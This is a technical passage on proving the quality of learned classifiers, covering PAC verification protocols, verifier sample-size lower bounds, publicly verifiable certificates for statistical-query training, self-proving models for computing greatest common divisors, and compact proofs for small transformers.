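The claims partly overlap because opt cannot be negative. R(h) ≤ b therefore implies R(h) ≤ opt + b, so a certificate of 15% also proves that the network's error is within 15 percentage points of the best in any class. To prove a smaller ε, the prover has to show that opt is well above zero, which is a claim about every classifier in the class.

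Mutreja and Shafer suggest a use for this stronger claim. A company could collect data, train a classifier and prove to its client that the result is good, while the client collects only a small sample. If the classifier errs on 10% of new inputs, the client may want to know whether the task is hard or the company trained carelessly, which a bound on the risk doesn't show.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies PAC verification to estimates of how individual training examples affect a model. It argues against using a cryptographic proof of computation there because a correctly executed computation can still give a poor estimate, much as correctly executed training can still produce an overfitted model. This objection is weaker against a cryptographic proof of a generalization bound, because a theorem connects the computed number to the population risk.

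### Proving near-optimality on the verifier's sample

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* gives a protocol that works for any finite class.

1. The verifier draws m labelled examples, where m is a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² and d is the VC dimension of the class. It sends them to the prover.
2. The prover returns a classifier h and claims that its error rate on these examples is within ε/2 of the lowest in the class.
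3. The two parties write this claim as a circuit, which runs every classifier in the class on every example, finds the lowest error rate and compares it with that of h.
4. The prover proves that the circuit outputs "yes", using an interactive proof by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The verifier accepts h if the proof succeeds.

The sample is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk of every classifier in the class is within ε/4 of its population risk. So R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε/4 ≤ (lowest empirical risk) + 3ε/4 ≤ opt + ε.

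The verifier's computing time grows with the size of the sample and the depth of the circuit, which depends only on logarithms of the number of examples and classifiers. The honest prover's time is polynomial in the number of classifiers, so no prover could run this protocol for the 25-million-weight network discussed earlier, which has 2^(800 million) possible settings. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* presents the result as a warning that PAC verification becomes trivial if the honest prover is allowed unlimited computing power.

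If h makes no errors on the sample, the search is unnecessary, because no classifier can do better. Large networks often reach zero training error, so their main obstacle is the size of the sample. With ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1, a VC dimension of 25 million requires 2.5 billion labelled pictures, as in the VC bound. With a much smaller sample, zero errors could mean only that the network had memorised the labels.

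This protocol also saves the verifier no data, because it would need a sample of the same size to learn the class by itself. A second protocol in the same paper saves labels. The verifier draws m inputs but obtains labels for only (8/ε) ln(2/δ) of them, which is 590 for ε = δ = 0.05. It shuffles all the inputs and asks the prover to label them. The prover can't tell which labels the verifier already knows, so a prover that mislabels more than a fraction ε/8 of the inputs gets at least one known label wrong with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The number of labels the verifier needs doesn't depend on the class, but it still needs all m inputs. Each input must also have a single correct label, or an honest prover would fail the check too.

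### How small the verifier's sample could be

Mutreja and Shafer proved that every class needs a verifier's sample that grows at least with the square root of its VC dimension. For δ = 1/3, their proof gives a minimum of

(0.005√d − 3)/ε²

labelled examples, even if the honest prover knows D completely.

The argument compares two situations. Take d inputs that the class shatters, and let D draw each equally often. In the first situation, the labels are fair coin tosses, so opt is 50%. In the second, a hidden pattern assigns a label to each input, and the observed labels match it slightly more than half the time, so some classifier in the class has an error below 50%. A prover in the second situation can behave exactly as an honest prover would in the first. The verifier can detect this only from inputs that appear more than once in its sample, because their labels agree slightly more than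 half the time. As in the birthday paradox, repeats are rare until the sample has about √d examples.

The table gives the two sample sizes for ε = 0.1, with a constant of 1 in the general protocol.

| VC dimension | General protocol | Minimum for any protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 million | 200 |
| 25 million | 2.5 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 15,500 |

For comparison, testing one fixed network to within ten percentage points at the same confidence takes 55 examples, regardless of the network's size. The minimum is therefore not prohibitive, even for a billion weights. The constant is so small that the formula gives no meaningful minimum below a VC dimension of 360,000. There is still no protocol that comes close to the minimum for neural networks.

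Mutreja and Shafer give a PAC verification protocol for a much simpler class than neural networks. Each classifier in the class labels a point positive if it lies in a union of d intervals between 0 and 1, and negative otherwise. The class has VC dimension 2d.

1. The prover cuts the line into 12d/ε pieces, each with the same share of its data, and reports how often each label occurs in each piece.
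2. The verifier uses its own sample to test whether this table describes D accurately. Such a test needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of pieces.
3. If the table passes, the verifier computes the best union of intervals from it.

The table contains enough detail because d intervals have only 2d endpoints, so all but 2d of the pieces lie entirely inside or outside the intervals. Those 2d pieces together hold only ε/6 of the data. The verifier's sample grows as √d/ε^2.5, which is the minimum possible growth in d. The honest prover needs a larger sample, which grows as d²/ε⁴. For 10,000 intervals and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the prover needs a trillion examples and the verifier about 30,000, while learning the class without help would take about two million.

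The test in the second step is called identity testing. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* shows that PAC verification in general is nearly equivalent to a form of identity testing suited to the class. This suggests why PAC verification is hard for neural networks. The prover would need a compact description of the distribution of photographs that is accurate enough to rank every network in the class, and nobody has such a description.

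Goldwasser and colleagues found classes for which the verifier still needs nearly d examples, at least if it must output a member of the class. In other cases, the saving in examples can be arbitrarily large. If both parties know that some classifier in the class makes no errors, opt is zero, and near-optimality only requires a risk of at most ε, which a plain test can establish. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* also gives protocols with efficient provers for several classes of Boolean functions. For functions of n bits that depend on only k of them, the verifier's sample doesn't grow with n. But these protocols assume that every string of bits is equally likely, which is far from true of photographs or text.

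### Replacing the VC dimension with a code length

The bounds in the earlier sections avoid the VC dimension by favouring some networks over others in advance. The same idea can reduce the sample in PAC verification. Instead of all settings of the weights, let the class contain only the networks with a code of at most L bits, of which there are at most 2^L. By the list bound, applied in both directions, every network in this class has an empirical risk within ε/2 of its population risk once the sample has

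2(L ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/ε²

examples. The best CIFAR-10 network of Lotfi and colleagues had a code of about 10,024 bits. For that length, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1.4 million pictures, however many weights the uncompressed network has.

The prover must then show that no network with a code that short has lower empirical risk than h. If h makes errors on the sample, as a heavily compressed network usually does, the prover has to rule out up to 2^10,024 other networks. Failing to find a better one after a long search is some evidence but not proof, and a verifier has no reason to believe that a prover who may be dishonest searched hard.

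PAC-Bayes has the same difficulty. Inverting the binary kl downwards gives a lower bound on R(Q) that also holds for all Q at once. To use it, the prover would have to show that no Q with a small KL term has a low empirical risk. A risk certificate avoids this problem because it concerns only the Q that the prover submits, which the verifier can evaluate directly.

Even a successful proof would cover only networks with short codes, and uncompressed CIFAR-10 networks make far fewer errors than the compressed one in this example. A compression or PAC-Bayes argument can therefore bound the submitted model's error, but it can't show whether the original class contains a much better model.

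### Published certificates for a training algorithm

Nobody expects gradient descent to find the best network in its class, so opt may be the wrong standard. Mutreja and Shafer propose comparing h with a particular algorithm instead. They require the verifier's output to have risk at most the algorithm's average risk plus ε. They use the average because the verifier can't see the sample used in any particular run.

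Their protocols cover algorithms that learn about D only through statistical queries. In a statistical query, the algorithm requests the average of some function over D, such as the share of pictures that a given classifier gets wrong. The algorithm must work with any answers accurate to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each entry of the gradient is an average over D.

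Each query may depend on earlier answers, so a learner who keeps reusing one sample can overfit to it, as in the majority-vote attack on a test set. To avoid this, the best methods need a sample that grows roughly with √k/τ² for k queries. But once the run is over, the queries are fixed, and by a union bound a fresh sample of about (ln k)/τ² examples is enough to check all the answers.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) turns this into a certificate that a learner can publish once and anyone can check later. For a deterministic algorithm, the certificate works as follows.

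1. The learner runs the algorithm and publishes the hypothesis h with the answers to all k queries.
2. A user reruns the algorithm with the published answers, which reproduces every query and finally h.
3. The user estimates all k averages on a fresh sample and rejects the certificate if any published answer is too far off.

The user's sample and the learner's can come from different distributions. If the certificate passes, h is a valid result of the algorithm on the user's distribution, and neither party has to assume anything about how the two distributions are related. A risk certificate, by contrast, covers only the distribution that produced S.

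For a large network, however, the costs are high. Suppose someone trains a network with a billion weights by 100,000 steps of gradient descent. Each step needs one query per weight, so k is 10^14. With τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a sample of

ln(2k/δ)/(2τ²) ≈ 180,000 examples,

which is modest. But the certificate contains 10^14 answers of about 6.6 bits each, or 83 terabytes. To check it, the user computes the gradient on all 180,000 examples at every step. Ordinary training with batches of 1,000 examples would take 180 times less computation.

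The tolerance is a further problem. If the whole gradient has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.00003, far below a tolerance of 0.01. A dishonest learner could reverse the sign of almost every entry and still pass. With τ at a tenth of a typical entry, the user's sample grows to about 1.8 trillion examples. (This assumes that the entries for single examples can vary over a range of width 1. If they vary less, fewer examples are enough.)

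Randomness in training adds another restriction, because Ngo and Kim's method for randomised algorithms allows only a constant number of stages that begin with fresh random numbers. The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of stages. Random starting weights count as one stage, but choosing a new random batch at every step would create 100,000 stages. The method also relies on cryptographic assumptions, which the version for deterministic algorithms doesn't need.

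Ngo and Kim also prove that a broad family of protocols based on statistical queries needs at least 2^(c√d) queries, for some constant c, to verify near-optimality in a class of VC dimension d. This follows from Mutreja and Shafer's minimum sample size, because a verifier that made few queries could answer them all from a smaller sample. For a large network with d = 25 million, √d is 5,000, so no such protocol is feasible unless c is tiny.

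A user who only wants to know the error rate of h can estimate it more easily by running h once on each of the 180,000 fresh examples in the gradient-descent calculation. The true error rate would be within about 0.3 percentage points of the measured rate at 95% confidence.

### Proving single answers

All of these guarantees concern averages over a distribution, so they can't assure a user that a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models that give a proof with each answer. A person writes a verification program for the task and proves that it is sound, meaning that for every input, no prover can make the program accept a wrong answer with probability above a small s.

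Their example is the greatest common divisor of two integers. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and give the integers −1 and 3 as its proof. The program checks that 6 divides both inputs and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A wrong answer never passes, so s is zero.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The table gives percentages for held-out pairs.

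| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on the program's verdicts | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6 | 96.0 |

The best of these models fails to prove 4% of its answers, but the user knows which ones and can try again or use another method. This protects against failures on rare inputs, which a risk certificate does not rule out. The program would also reject wrong answers caused by a backdoor or by a change in the distribution of inputs, though a change in inputs could lower the share of answers with valid proofs.

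With such a program, one can also bound the model's average risk without labels. If 960 of 1,000 fresh inputs lead to an accepted answer, the binomial tail bound limits the share of unproved answers to about 5.2% at 95% confidence. If s is zero, the same bound applies to the model's error rate.

The main limitation of self-proving models is that the task needs a precise definition of a correct answer and a program that can check answers. Nobody can write such a program for whether a photograph shows a cat. Amit and colleagues also train a separate model for each task. They describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a practical form of their reinforcement learning method, but the checkers in RLVR need not provide proofs. A checker that compares answers with stored solutions can score training problems but can't check the answer to a user's new question.

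When the task also has a known, finite distribution of inputs, a verifier can calculate the model's average accuracy without sampling. For example, if the inputs are ordered pairs of positive integers up to 10,000, the verifier can run the model on all 100 million pairs and weight each result by the pair's probability. This gives the exact accuracy, with no failure probability δ. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs of this kind, which they called compact proofs, for small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They studied how the weights produce the answer and used this to cover many inputs with one calculation, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. The bound holds only for the distribution written into the proof, so the method can't be applied to photographs or ordinary text, whose distribution nobody can write down.
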